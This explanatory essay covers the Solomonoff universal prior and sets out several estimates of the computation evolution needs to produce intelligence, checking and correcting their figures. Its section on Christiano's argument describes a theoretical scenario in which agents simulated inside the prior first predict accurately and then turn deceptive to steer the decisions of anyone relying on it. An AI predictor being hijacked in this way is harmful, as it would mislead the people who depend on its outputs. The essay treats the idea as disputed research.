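# The computation evolution needs to produce intelligence, and why the universal prior does not charge for it

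## What the universal prior is and why evolved life matters to it

The universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, assigns a probability to every possible string of data. Ray Solomonoff published it in 1964. A prior is the probability someone gives a hypothesis before looking at the evidence. Solomonoff's prior treats every computer program as a hypothesis and gives longer programs less weight.

A program's running time does not affect its weight in the universal prior. This matters because quite a short program might specify the laws of a simple universe and apply them for so many steps that life, and eventually intelligent life, evolves inside the simulation. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), has argued that such beings could influence the predictions of anyone who relied on the universal prior. His argument sets no limit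 on the computation evolution can use. One can roughly estimate how much evolution needs, and then ask whether the argument still holds for a prior that gives less weight to programs requiring more computation.

### Programs as coin flips

The prior needs a fixed computer to run the programs on, and theorists use a universal Turing machine. A Turing machine, the model of computation that Alan Turing described in 1936, has a tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a table of rules. For each internal state and each symbol under the head, the table determines what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. Most Turing machines do one job, but a universal machine can do the job of any other if its input tape holds a description of that machine, which serves as the program. An ordinary laptop with unlimited memory would be universal. The tape holds only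 0s and 1s, so a program is a string of bits, and its length is the number of bits.

Suppose someone fills the input tape by flipping a fair coin, writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The chance that the tape begins with the three-bit program 110 is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/8. For a program of n bits, the chance is 2^(-n), which is the program's weight. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a program that is ten bits longer has 1/1,024 of the weight. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Universal Predictors* that drawing a sample from the universal prior only requires putting random bits on the input tape and seeing what the machine prints. The one technical requirement is a convention for where a program ends, so that no complete program is also the beginning of a longer one. Without it, the weights could add up to more than 1.

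Many different programs can print the same string, and the string's probability is the sum of their weights. For a universal machine U and a string x,

M(x) = Σ 2^(-ℓ(p)), with the sum over all programs p that make U print an output beginning with x,

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. A million 1s in a row have a high probability for a string of that length, because a brief loop prints them. A typical string of a million coin flips has no program much shorter than itself, so its probability is minute. The shortest program does most of the work in the sum. Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012), in *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*, rely on a theorem to this effect by the computer scientist Leonid Levin: if the shortest program for a string has K bits, the string's probability is 2^(-K), up to a constant factor that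 is the same for all strings.

The length of a program depends on the choice of universal machine. The difference in length between two machines is limited, because each can run a translator for the other, and the translator has a fixed length. But Soler-Toscano and colleagues warn that this fixed length can be very large in practice, which makes bit counts for short strings unreliable.

### Predicting the bit after 0101

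To use the prior for prediction, compare the strings that might come next. After 0101 the candidates are 01010 and 01011, and the probability that the next bit is 0 is

M(01010) / (M(01010) + M(01011)).

The denominator is the sum of the two candidates because some programs print 0101 and then nothing more, and those programs are irrelevant to which bit comes next.

Suppose a 12-bit program prints 01 over and over, a 15-bit program prints 0101 and then 1s forever, and we ignore all other programs. The shorter program has 2^3 = 8 times the weight of the longer one, so after 0101 the predicted probability that the next bit is 0 is 8/9. If the next bit is 1, the shorter program is eliminated and the longer one alone determines later predictions. Evidence only eliminates programs, so those that remain keep their original weights relative to one another.

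Nobody can compute the true values of M, because no general procedure can tell which programs that have printed nothing so far will eventually print 01010. For very small machines, though, exhaustive search is possible. Delahaye and Zenil (2011), in *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings*, ran all 11,019,960,576 Turing machines with four states and two symbols and counted the outputs of those that halted. About 410,000 machines printed 01010 and about 370,000 printed 01011, which gives 0 a probability of about 53 per cent after 0101. After 010101, the probability of another 0 rises to about 73 per cent in their figures. Soler-Toscano and colleagues later found that 01010 was the 48th most frequent output of five-state machines and 01011 the 51st. These counts are only a stand-in for the prior, because they give every machine of one size the same weight and record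 whole outputs instead of beginnings. But they show that counting machines can be enough to produce a preference for regular continuations.

Theorists value the prior because a predictor that uses it makes only a limited number of errors on any stream a computer could generate. If the shortest program for an endless stream is N bits long, then, as Grau-Moya and colleagues describe the result, the predictor makes fewer than N errors and predicts perfectly from then on. The predictor always chooses the continuation with more weight, so each error eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The true program keeps its weight of 2^(-N) throughout, so the errors must eventually stop. The guarantee holds however long the true program takes to run.

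### Christiano's argument

The standard statement of Christiano's argument is Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). "Malign" here means that agents control part of the weight behind a prediction and use it for their own aims. The argument has four steps, and the first is that simple laws can be written briefly. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are, and every other cell is dead at the next tick. These rules are the entire physics, yet they can generate patterns as complicated as any computation.

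Next, a long run of such a universe produces evolved agents with preferences, which the literature calls consequentialists. Xu gives two reasons to expect them. Natural selection is a simple regularity that could arise under many sets of laws, and once agents exist in a hospitable universe they have reason to spread, so late in the run they control much of what happens. The program doesn't have to specify the agents, because the laws, a starting pattern and enough time are supposed to produce them.

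These agents may then infer that somebody uses the output of their universe to make predictions. They could not observe this, but they could discover that their physics is simple, realise that a short program therefore generates their world, and conclude that anyone who predicts with the universal prior gives that program appreciable weight. A program that simulates a universe also needs a read-out rule that specifies what part of the simulation counts as its output. In the Game of Life, the rule might take the state of one particular cell at regular intervals. For the actual universe, Xu imagines a program that prints 1 for every hour after the start of 2100 in which a cubic metre of iron lies on the Moon, and 0 for every other hour. People who cared about that program's predictions could change them by moving iron to or from the Moon. That program is far too complex to get much weight in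 the prior, so agents who understood the prior would look for simpler read-out rules and take control of whatever those rules sample.

With this control, the agents may shape the output. They must first predict accurately to have any influence, because a single wrong bit eliminates their program. So they would simulate other universes, find one in which somebody is about to base an important decision on the universal prior, and reproduce that person's data exactly up to the decision. After that, they could output whatever continuation they wanted.

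Xu argues that a program can predict correctly and then turn deceptive without needing extra bits to describe the deception. The program contains laws of physics and a read-out rule, and the agents choose their strategy themselves once they exist. This life-bearing program can be long and still compete with the intended program, which models the real source of the data and is long too. To predict what a certain person will type next, the intended program might have to simulate the universe from its beginning and then pick out one keyboard on one planet.

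The conclusion is still disputed. Xu records several objections, including that the agents would have to simulate other worlds with their own resources, even though the prior does not penalise their program for computation, and might decide that the influence was not worth it. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth says he was partly persuaded because Solomonoff's method does not account for the predictor being a physical thing inside the universe it predicts. The prior does not favour data from a machine or a brain over data from the interior of a star, so the intended program needs extra bits to specify that its data come from a machine or a brain. Simulated agents who care only about decision makers get much of that narrowing without the extra bits. Wyeth still guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign" in practice. The argument requires a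 great deal of the simulating civilisation, and the hypothesis that it is about to intervene loses weight every time an important moment passes without interference.

### The price of a long run

Most of that dispute concerns the motives and abilities of the agents. A more basic difficulty is that evolving agents from simple laws may take an astronomically long computation. However, a program's weight under the universal prior does not depend on how long it runs.

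Small Turing machines show that a slightly longer program can run for far longer. Delahaye and Zenil could stop every four-state machine after 107 steps, because no four-state machine that halts runs for longer. Soler-Toscano and colleagues cite a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Specifying a particular four-state machine takes about 33 bits and a particular five-state machine about 45, so some eleven extra bits allow a run about 440,000 times as long. Machines that run for a long time before halting are rare. In a sample of some 12 billion five-state machines, only 50 halted between step 500 and step 5,000. But rarity does not lower a program's weight in the universal prior beyond the effect of its length, and Christiano's argument requires only one short program that runs long enough.

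Estimates of evolution's computation use the floating-point operation, or FLOP, as their unit. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP measures an amount of work, and FLOP/s (FLOP per second) measures a speed. A supercomputer that runs at 10^18 FLOP/s performs about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, whereas the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra estimated that animal brains performed about 10^41 FLOP over the course of evolution. A Turing machine takes many elementary steps to perform a single FLOP, and how many depends on the machine, so a program that actually performs a given number of FLOP runs for at least that many steps.

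For numbers this large, the exponent matters most. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^44 is three orders of magnitude above 10^41. To compare computation with program length, we convert the factor into bits. A factor of two is one bit, a factor of ten is about 3.32 bits, and a factor of a million is about 20. We use bits because a speed prior, a variant that penalizes programs for running time as well as length, typically adds the logarithm of the running time to the length. Even rough estimates of computation are therefore useful, since an error of three orders of magnitude changes the penalty by only about ten bits.

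The calculation of the life-bearing program's running time starts with brain activity, the easiest part of evolution to quantify. It then adds the computation needed to simulate the bodies, climate and chemistry around the brains, and allows for all the planets on which life never began or never became intelligent. The program's weight under the universal prior doesn't depend on this running time, only on the number of bits needed to specify the laws, the starting conditions and the read-out rule. A speed prior also counts bits for the running time, and a predictor with limited computing power may be unable to run the program at all.

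## Estimating the computation done by animal brains

Estimates of brain activity start from biologists' rough counts of animals and neurons. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) used such counts to forecast when developers might be able to afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One of its reference points, the evolution anchor, is the computation that all animal brains performed between the first neurons and modern humans. Cotra put it at about 10^41 FLOP.

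### From nematodes to 10^41 FLOP

The evolution anchor is the product of three numbers:

total FLOP = seconds since the first neurons × animals alive at one time × FLOP/s per animal.

Virtually all animals have neurons, so Cotra assumes that nervous systems appeared around the time animals split from the other eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus). That was some 600 million years ago, or 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounds to 10^16. For the other two numbers she uses nematodes, a group of small worms. Between 10^20 and 10^22 of them are alive at any time, and she takes the middle figure, 10^21. The best-studied species, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to one another. Cotra assumes that each worm performs 10^4 FLOP/s, or slightly more than one operation per synapse per second. The total is then

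10^16 seconds × 10^21 worms × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP.

Cotra describes the nematode as a stand-in for the "average ancestor". The phrase is misleading because living nematodes are not ancestors of humans and the sum includes animals whose descendants never became intelligent. A visual summary of her method by the research group Epoch AI marks every branch of the evolutionary tree that has neurons, not just the one leading to humans.

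She chose such a small animal because small animals have always been numerous. People and nematodes now do similar amounts of computing. Cotra estimates that a human brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, so seven billion people perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, compared with 10^25 for the nematodes. But the human population was tiny until recently, whereas the number of animals with very small nervous systems has probably stayed about the same. About 100 billion people have ever lived, and on Cotra's figures a brain performs about 10^24 FLOP by the age of 32. Together, their brains have performed roughly 10^35 FLOP, a millionth of the total over the whole period.

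Cotra says she spent less time on this anchor than on any other. She may have set it too low, because it leaves out the cells from which neurons evolved, and because simulating the DNA of early animals might take more computation than simulating their few neurons. But she thinks engineers could do better than natural selection, for instance by using smaller populations. She left her central estimate at 10^41 FLOP partly as a "fudge" to allow for what she had omitted.

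### Counting neurons instead of animals

Eight years earlier, in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) had started from neurons to assess whether engineers could produce intelligence by rerunning evolution on a computer. About 10^19 insects are alive today, and if each had the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, there would be 10^24 insect neurons. They multiplied this by ten to allow for birds, reptiles, mammals, small crustaceans and other animals, which gave 10^25. They meant the figure to be high, since most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand neurons. People again contribute almost nothing, since before agriculture there were fewer than 10^7 of them, with fewer than 10^18 neurons in all.

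The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on how much detail the simulation includes. A very simple model needs about 1,000 FLOP to simulate one neuron for one second. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which calculates the electrical currents across the cell's membrane, needs 1.2 million. Multicompartmental models, which divide the cell into many sections, need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as the Hodgkin–Huxley model. Models that treat groups of neurons as single units need 100 to 1,000 times less than the simple model, or 1 to 10 FLOP per neuron per second.

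Shulman and Bostrom imagined a computer that gets through a billion years of evolution in one year. It would have to run a billion times faster than life itself, at a speed of

10^25 neurons × FLOP/s per neuron × 10^9.

They gave the range as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. This is a speed, so to compare it with Cotra's total we have to multiply it by the number of seconds in a year, about 3.15 × 10^7. The range becomes 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP. Recalculating each case from their inputs gives somewhat different figures:

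| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed for a one-year rerun (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Simple | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2 × 10^6 | 1.2 × 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Multicompartmental | 1.2 × 10^9 to 1.2 × 10^10 | 1.2 × 10^43 to 1.2 × 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

The high end of their range follows from the inputs, but the low end doesn't. Their least computationally demanding model gives 10^34 FLOP/s, a thousand times more than the 10^31 they printed. To get down to 10^31, a model would have to use only one operation per neuron every 17 minutes, and none of the models they describe uses so few. The corrected low end implies a total about three times larger than Cotra's, whereas the printed one implies a total about 300 times smaller.

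### Why the two counts differ

With the simple neuron model, Shulman and Bostrom's total is about 3,000 times Cotra's. A factor of about three comes from their assuming a billion years, while she rounded 600 million years down to 10^16 seconds. The rest comes in roughly equal parts from the number of neurons and the computation per neuron per second.

*C. elegans* has 302 neurons, as the roboticist Alan Winfield notes in *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution* (2014). Cotra's 10^21 worms therefore have about 3 × 10^23 neurons, and Shulman and Bostrom's count is 33 times larger. A tenth of the neurons in their count belong to insects, and the rest are an allowance for other animals. Cotra's calculation leaves out both insects and these other animals. Insects have three times as many neurons in total as nematodes if a typical insect has as many as a fruit fly, but about a tenth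 as many if it has only 3,000, in which case leaving insects out makes little difference.

Cotra's estimate of 10^4 FLOP/s per worm is about 33 FLOP/s per neuron, a thirtieth of the figure in the simple model. Her figure is low because a nematode's neurons have few synapses, about 25 each. According to Winfield, the human brain has 85 billion neurons and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, which is between 1,000 and 12,000 synapses per neuron. Cotra's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for a human brain is therefore about 12,000 FLOP/s per neuron. Her figures per neuron roughly follow the number of synapses, whereas Shulman and Bostrom assign the same amount of computation to every neuron in every animal. Cotra's approach seems better suited to a sum in which nearly all the animals are tiny.

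### Estimates from energy

In 2023 Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, tried to avoid counting animals at all. They took the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun and asked how much computation it could have supported. Their spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, uses a simple formula:

FLOP = energy available / energy per FLOP.

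They estimated the energy per FLOP from humans in two ways. The caloric approach divides all the energy in a person's food by the brain's computation. The brain energy approach counts only the energy the brain uses. A human body runs on about 100 watts (joules per second) and a brain on about 20. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, that is about 10^13 FLOP per joule under the caloric approach and 5 × 10^13 under the brain energy approach.

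The figure of 10^15 FLOP/s comes from Joe Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He thought this speed was more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain.

Ahuja and Schmidt regarded their results as upper bounds, because an average joule of sunlight surely produced less computation than a joule inside a person. Much of the sunlight was reflected or only warmed the air. The bounds were about 2 × 10^40 FLOP for the caloric approach and 6 × 10^40 for the brain energy approach, both slightly below Cotra's total. Their best guesses were far lower, at about 2 × 10^37 and 9 × 10^37. They warned in their online summary that it was a draft and might not be fully fact-checked.

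The results seem to contain a large error. Ahuja and Schmidt put the Earth's energy budget at 4 × 10^24 joules a year. By their figures, about 23 per cent of solar energy goes back into space and the atmosphere absorbs 29 per cent, which leaves about 1.9 × 10^24 joules a year at the surface. That energy would support 1.9 × 10^37 FLOP at the body's efficiency and 9.5 × 10^37 at the brain's. These numbers are almost exactly their best guesses for all of evolution, but they cover only one year of sunlight. The calculation probably never multiplied by the number of years. Over a billion years, the best guesses would become about 2 × 10^46 and 9 × 10^46 FLOP. If the upper bounds contain the same error, their closeness to Cotra's 10^41 is a coincidence.

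Sunlight is a very generous starting point, because most of it never enters a living thing. Winfield's energy figures allow a tighter check. He cites an estimate that photosynthesis captures about 3,000 exajoules (3 × 10^21 joules) a year, less than 0.2 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the surface. He assumes half that rate before plants spread across the land, around 390 million years ago. On these assumptions, photosynthesis has captured about 1.5 × 10^30 joules in the 600 million years since the first neurons. If all of that energy had passed through bodies that compute as efficiently as a human's, it would have supported about 1.5 × 10^43 FLOP.

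Cotra's total is less than a hundredth of this. That share is believable, since plants and microbes use much of the energy and most animals have small brains for their size. A human brain uses about 2.4 × 10^-10 watts per neuron. At that rate, Shulman and Bostrom's 10^25 neurons would need about 25 times as much power as all photosynthesis provides. The neurons of insects and other small animals are often much smaller than human ones and need less energy, so this doesn't rule out the count, but it suggests that the count is too high, as Shulman and Bostrom intended it to be.

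### The input that matters most

Uncertainty about when neurons appeared changes the total by a factor of two or three, and uncertainty about the number of nematodes changes it by a factor of ten in either direction. The conversion from brain activity to FLOP can change it far more. Ahuja and Schmidt report that the estimates Carlsmith reviewed for a single human brain run from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. If estimates for nematodes are uncertain in the same proportion, Cotra's 10^41 FLOP could be anything from 10^38 to 7 × 10^47, a range of almost ten orders of magnitude, or about 33 bits. Shulman and Bostrom's neuron models cover a similar range, from 1 to 1.2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron.

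This range is wide mainly because researchers disagree about how much of what happens inside a neuron affects the animal's behaviour, so better counts of animals would not narrow it much. If a worm's behaviour depends only on which neurons fire and how strongly they connect, one or two operations per synapse per second may be enough. If it also depends on the detailed chemistry of each cell, the computation needed could be millions of times greater. Energy estimates have the same problem, because they also rely on a figure for the computing speed of a human brain.

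The choice of which animals to count matters nearly as much. Winfield also made a lower estimate that counts only the direct line of human ancestors, from single-celled organisms onward. He guessed that breeding populations were small, such as 1,000 individuals for early hominids and 10,000 for early mammals. He estimated that the whole line used about 8,000 exajoules of energy, although the inputs in his table multiply to about 790. At the efficiency of a human body, 790 exajoules would support about 8 × 10^33 FLOP, less than a ten-millionth of Cotra's total.

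Winfield didn't think this line could have evolved alone. Human ancestors ate plants and insects, many plants need insects to pollinate them, and species shape the conditions in which other species evolve. He concluded that nobody can know how much of life on Earth was necessary for humans to appear. Counting every animal, as Cotra did, at least avoids guessing. It also suits a program that simulates a whole world, since such a program can't single out in advance the animals that will matter.

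### What the total leaves open

10^41 FLOP is a reasonable central estimate for the neural activity of animals during one evolutionary history that ended in human intelligence. The minimum needed to evolve intelligence could be much lower. Shulman and Bostrom point out that natural selection is very inefficient. Mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring, and much selection goes into contests between parasites and immune systems. Large brains also use energy and take longer to mature, so selection often works against them. An engineer could avoid these problems and reward intelligence directly.

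Shulman and Bostrom could not say how much computation this would save, but suggested 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude as possibilities. Saving 25 would reduce Cotra's total to 10^16 FLOP, the computation one human brain does in ten seconds, which is hard to believe. Saving 5 or 10 is easier to imagine.

The life-bearing program in Christiano's argument has no engineer to reduce its computation in these ways. Describing an artificial environment that tests for intelligence would lengthen the program and reduce its weight. Under the universal prior, a short program that evolves life inefficiently can therefore outweigh a longer, more efficient one.

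Running such a program could also take much more than 10^41 FLOP. Cotra's figure of 10^4 FLOP/s is for imitating a worm's nervous system with a model that somebody has already built. A program that contains only physical laws has no such model, so it has to calculate the behaviour of the matter that makes up the worm's neurons, the rest of its body and the soil around it. It also has to do this everywhere its laws apply, including places where life never starts.

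## Estimating the cost of simulating the world around the brains

A neuron's activity depends on the signals that reach it. A worm turns away from a chemical in the soil because its sensory neurons react to the chemical, so a simulation of the turn must also compute where the chemical is. Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP covers only the nervous systems. In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022), Nuño Sempere objected that this omission could make the estimate too low by many orders of magnitude. He compared the problem to running AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The computer has to keep track of the board as well as run the network that chooses the moves.

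Animals also need bodies. The blogger Meandering Moose argues in *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* that neurons have no special place in evolution. A person learns through changes in the brain, so brain activity is a fair measure of the work behind one lifetime's learning. Evolution, by contrast, changes DNA, and natural selection acts on it through the survival and reproduction of whole animals. For example, a worm with a defective gut dies young even if its neurons work well.

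An engineer could leave some of this out, but the life-bearing program has to compute all of it. The program applies the same laws to the atoms in a neuron, a raindrop and a rock, and it does not mark which atoms belong to a brain.

### Games and weather

Sempere's least demanding example of an environment is the video game Minecraft, which needs hardware capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. His most demanding is a planet as large as the Earth with a complex atmosphere, which might be far beyond what current supercomputers can simulate. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated totals for examples like these by assuming that the hardware runs for 10^16 seconds. The total is 5 × 10^27 FLOP for Minecraft and 4 × 10^29 FLOP for a model of the global atmosphere.

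The figure for the atmosphere is too high, because that computer simulates a day of weather in about 25 minutes. The model uses 4 × 10^16 FLOP per simulated day, so 600 million years of weather would take about 9 × 10^27 FLOP. Sempere also mentions a £1.2 billion weather supercomputer that runs at 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. In 10^16 seconds it would perform 6 × 10^32 FLOP, which is still less than a hundred-millionth of Cotra's total.

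Simulating weather takes little computation because the models treat each large block of air as uniform and contain no animals. Suppose instead that the surroundings received as much computation as the brains, 10^25 FLOP/s. That is 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per square metre of the Earth's surface, enough to run four copies of Minecraft on every ten-metre square, which seems ample for scenery. But an average square metre also holds two million nematodes, so each would get only 10^4 FLOP/s for its body and the soil it pushes through, which seems very little.

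Evolution may not need a realistic environment to produce intelligence. Cotra suggested in her report that some abstract mathematical environments could take very little computation to run and still be rich enough for extremely intelligent agents. She also thought programs that play video games used roughly as much computation as the games themselves, in which case adding the environment would only double her total. Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar case, pointing to programs that prove theorems or compete in simple tournaments. A good test of an animal's abilities might take far fewer operations than simulating its brain for a lifetime. They thought it unlikely that the best environment for evolving intelligence would copy nature as closely as possible.

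These replies are plausible for an engineer, but nobody knows how simple the environment can be. Sempere asked for the least detailed world in which natural selection could be expected to produce intelligence, and how much computation it would take to simulate. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours on the first question and gave up. They noted that any answer would rest on speculation about what evolution might have needed instead of what it actually used.

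### The Landauer bound

The AI forecaster Ege Erdil avoided choosing a level of detail by starting from energy. As Ahuja and Schmidt describe his method, he treated the whole Earth as a computer and applied Landauer's principle, which gives the least energy a computer can use to erase one bit of information:

energy per bit = k × T × ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. At 3 K, roughly the temperature of outer space, erasing a bit takes about 3 × 10^-23 joules. The Earth's energy budget of 4 × 10^24 joules a year would therefore allow about 10^47 erasures a year.

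Erdil then reduced this number for four reasons. The Earth's surface is at about 300 K, so each erasure takes a hundred times more energy. One FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures. Real physical systems use perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 times more energy than the theoretical minimum, and evolution uses only a hundredth to a thousandth of the Earth's energy. Together these reduce the number by 10 to 13 orders of magnitude. Erdil took off 11, which leaves 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 in a billion years. The full range of reductions would give 10^43 to 10^46 FLOP in a billion years.

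The allowance for inefficiency is the most doubtful of the four. Scientific American's *To Find Life in the Universe, Find the Computation* reports a 2017 finding by the biologist Chris Kempes and his colleagues that cells come within a factor of ten of the Landauer limit when they add an amino acid to a protein. If all of life worked that efficiently, Erdil's total would rise to between 10^48 and 10^49 FLOP. *Life's Energy and Information* cites a separate estimate by Gorshkov that all living things have a combined capacity of 10^35 bits per second. He assumed that life computes close to the limit, using the energy supplied by photosynthesis. Over a billion years that is 3 × 10^51 bits, or 3 × 10^48 to 3 × 10^49 FLOP at Erdil's conversion rate.

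More seriously, the bound limits how much information processing could have happened on Earth, rather than how much computation the life-bearing program needs to simulate Earth. Landauer's principle applies only when information is erased. A moon that circles a planet without friction erases no information, so this method assigns its motion zero computation, yet a program must still calculate the moon's position at every step. Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge that simulating a process may take more energy than the process itself. A simulation could therefore need far more than 10^45 FLOP.

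### Simulating atoms

Meandering Moose chose to simulate molecules because DNA is a molecule. The estimate allows 10^28 atoms for each of 10^10 people, multiplies by a million to cover other life and the environment, and assumes one calculation per atom per second:

10^28 × 10^10 × 10^6 atoms × 10^16 seconds × 1 FLOP per atom per second = 10^60 FLOP.

The original post gives 10^40 atoms and a total of 10^70 FLOP, but its factors multiply to 10^44 atoms and 10^60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt use the corrected total.

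Even so, 10^60 is much too low for a simulation of the Earth's atoms. Nothing in the post supports the factor of a million, and 10^44 atoms is fewer than the atmosphere alone contains. The whole Earth has about 10^50. One calculation per atom per second is also far too few, as Meandering Moose concedes. Atoms in a molecule vibrate so fast that molecular simulations usually advance in steps of about a femtosecond, or 10^-15 seconds. With one FLOP per atom per step, the total is 10^75 FLOP for 10^44 atoms and 10^81 for the whole Earth. The true total would be higher still, because each atom's motion depends on the atoms around it. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that in detailed methods the amount of computation grows faster than the number of atoms.

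Shulman and Bostrom expected something like this. They wrote that simulating the world with complete microphysical accuracy would push the requirements to "utterly infeasible proportions", whereas evolution had a realistic world "for free".

### The observable universe

A program that starts from simple conditions also has to produce the Sun and the Earth, so it may have to simulate much more than one planet. In 2002 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in *Computational capacity of the universe* that, since the Big Bang, all the matter in the observable universe could have performed at most about 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits, or on 10^120 bits if gravity can store information too.

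Lloyd's limit comes from quantum mechanics. By the Margolus–Levitin theorem, a system with average energy E above its lowest possible energy can make at most 2E/πħ changes per second from one state to another that is perfectly distinguishable from it. (The symbol ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10^-34 joule-seconds.) Lloyd took the energy of all the matter in the observable universe, applied the theorem and multiplied by the age of the universe. Ignoring small numerical factors, the result is

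operations ≈ ρc^5t^4/ħ ≈ (t/t_P)^2 ≈ 10^120,

where ρ is the density of the universe, c is the speed of light, t is the universe's age and t_P is the Planck time, about 5.4 × 10^-44 seconds.

Lloyd interprets the number as both an upper limit on the computation that matter could have done and a lower limit on the operations a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe directly. He also offers a more controversial interpretation, that the universe is itself a computer and has performed 10^120 operations. Most of these would be particles moving and interacting.

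*Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe* (Kurian, 2025) applies the same reasoning to life on Earth. Cells with nuclei contain protein fibres that hold networks of tryptophan, a light-absorbing molecule. Kurian's group measured the fibres' fluorescence and found evidence that a network can share the energy of a single photon and release it faster than one molecule could, an effect called superradiance. From this he estimates that a bundle of fibres could perform up to 10^13 operations per second, compared with about 1,000 for a neuron in conventional models.

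He assumes 465 billion tonnes of carbon in such organisms, a billionth of a gram of carbon per cell and 100 fibres per cell. That gives about 5 × 10^41 operations per second, which he rounds to 10^41. He gives 10^60 operations as an upper bound for the Earth's whole history, but multiplying the unrounded rate by the Earth's age gives only about 7 × 10^58, less than a tenth of that bound. The difference matters little for an upper bound, but it weakens Kurian's conjecture that life's total is about the square root of the universe's 10^120.

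Kurian's bound also doesn't show how much computation evolution used. The fluorescence measurements are evidence that the shared states exist, but they don't show that cells use those states to process information. By his figures, correcting errors at the maximum rate throughout a human brain could involve up to 10^5 watts, about 5,000 times the power a brain uses. Unlike the bound, his estimate for conventional neurons, about 10^25 operations per second for all animals, matches Cotra's figure in FLOP/s.

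### Physical operations and FLOP

Kurian's bound and the molecular estimate are both 10^60, but they are in different units, with no fixed conversion between them. Lloyd and Kurian count changes of physical state, such as the flip of a single nuclear spin, while the molecular estimate is in FLOP. A computer has to change many states to perform one FLOP, because each number in the operation takes up many bits. But a conventional computer may also need many FLOP to calculate what happens in one physical change.

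*An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* measures life's computation in nucleotide operations, each of which copies one DNA base into RNA. It puts life's potential speed at 10^39 operations per second, assuming all DNA is active at once. Kurian says the enzyme that does the copying releases roughly 10 kT of energy per operation, or about 4 × 10^-20 joules. At 10^39 operations per second, life would need about 300 times the Earth's energy budget.

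The difference between quantum and conventional computers could matter even more. Lloyd's lower limit is for a quantum computer, whereas the universal prior uses a Turing machine. The standard way to simulate a quantum system exactly on a conventional computer is to store a list with a number for every combination of states its parts could be in. Each extra two-state particle doubles the number of entries. Kurian calculates that 27 such particles take about a gigabyte of memory and 37 take a terabyte. For 300 particles, the list would have more entries than the observable universe has atoms. A program that simulated a quantum universe exactly this way would run for far more than 10^120 steps. A universe with non-quantum laws, such as the Game of Life, avoids this problem.

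### Why saving computation can cost weight

People who pay for computation have good reason to avoid such waste. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) estimates that simulating every atom in the observable universe in real time would take more than 10^80 FLOP/s, compared with 10^15 to 10^20 for one human mind. It suggests that simulations that need less computation should therefore be more numerous.

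The universal prior does not favor faster programs. The 10^41 estimate relies on a shortcut, simulating brains and skipping the rest. A program that did this would need a model of a neuron, a way for genes to build nervous systems, and rules for what animals sense, eat and die of. If these added just 1,000 bits, the space that 125 characters of plain text take up, the program's weight would fall by a factor of 2^1000, or about 10^301. The program would run many orders of magnitude faster, but its speed would not raise its weight under this prior.

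Simulating only the Earth has a similar drawback. The program would have to specify a young planet with oceans, an atmosphere and a source of sunlight, as well as what happens at the edge of the simulated region. A whole universe with a simple beginning might need a much shorter description, because its laws would produce the planets.

A short program can waste a lot of computation on empty space. The simplest way to run a universe on a grid is to update every cell at every tick, whether or not anything is there. Skipping empty regions would take extra instructions for recognising them. Nobody knows whether space has such a grid, but if the cells were one Planck length wide (about 10^-35 metres) and each tick lasted one Planck time, the observable universe would have taken about 10^243 cell updates so far. Lloyd's total is more than 120 orders of magnitude smaller, partly because his method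 counts energy, while a grid program also updates cells that contain almost none.

A short program could run faster than this. Limiting the size of the grid may take only a few bits, and a universe with coarse, simple laws could need a shorter program and run faster than one with realistic atoms. But nobody knows which simple laws would let intelligence evolve. For a world with physics like ours, 10^41 and 10^45 FLOP are both far too low, and even the 10^81 estimate covers only one planet.

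| Estimate | Total | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft hardware for 10^16 seconds (Ahuja and Schmidt) | 5 × 10^27 FLOP | One simple game world | Brains, realistic physics and nearly all of the planet |
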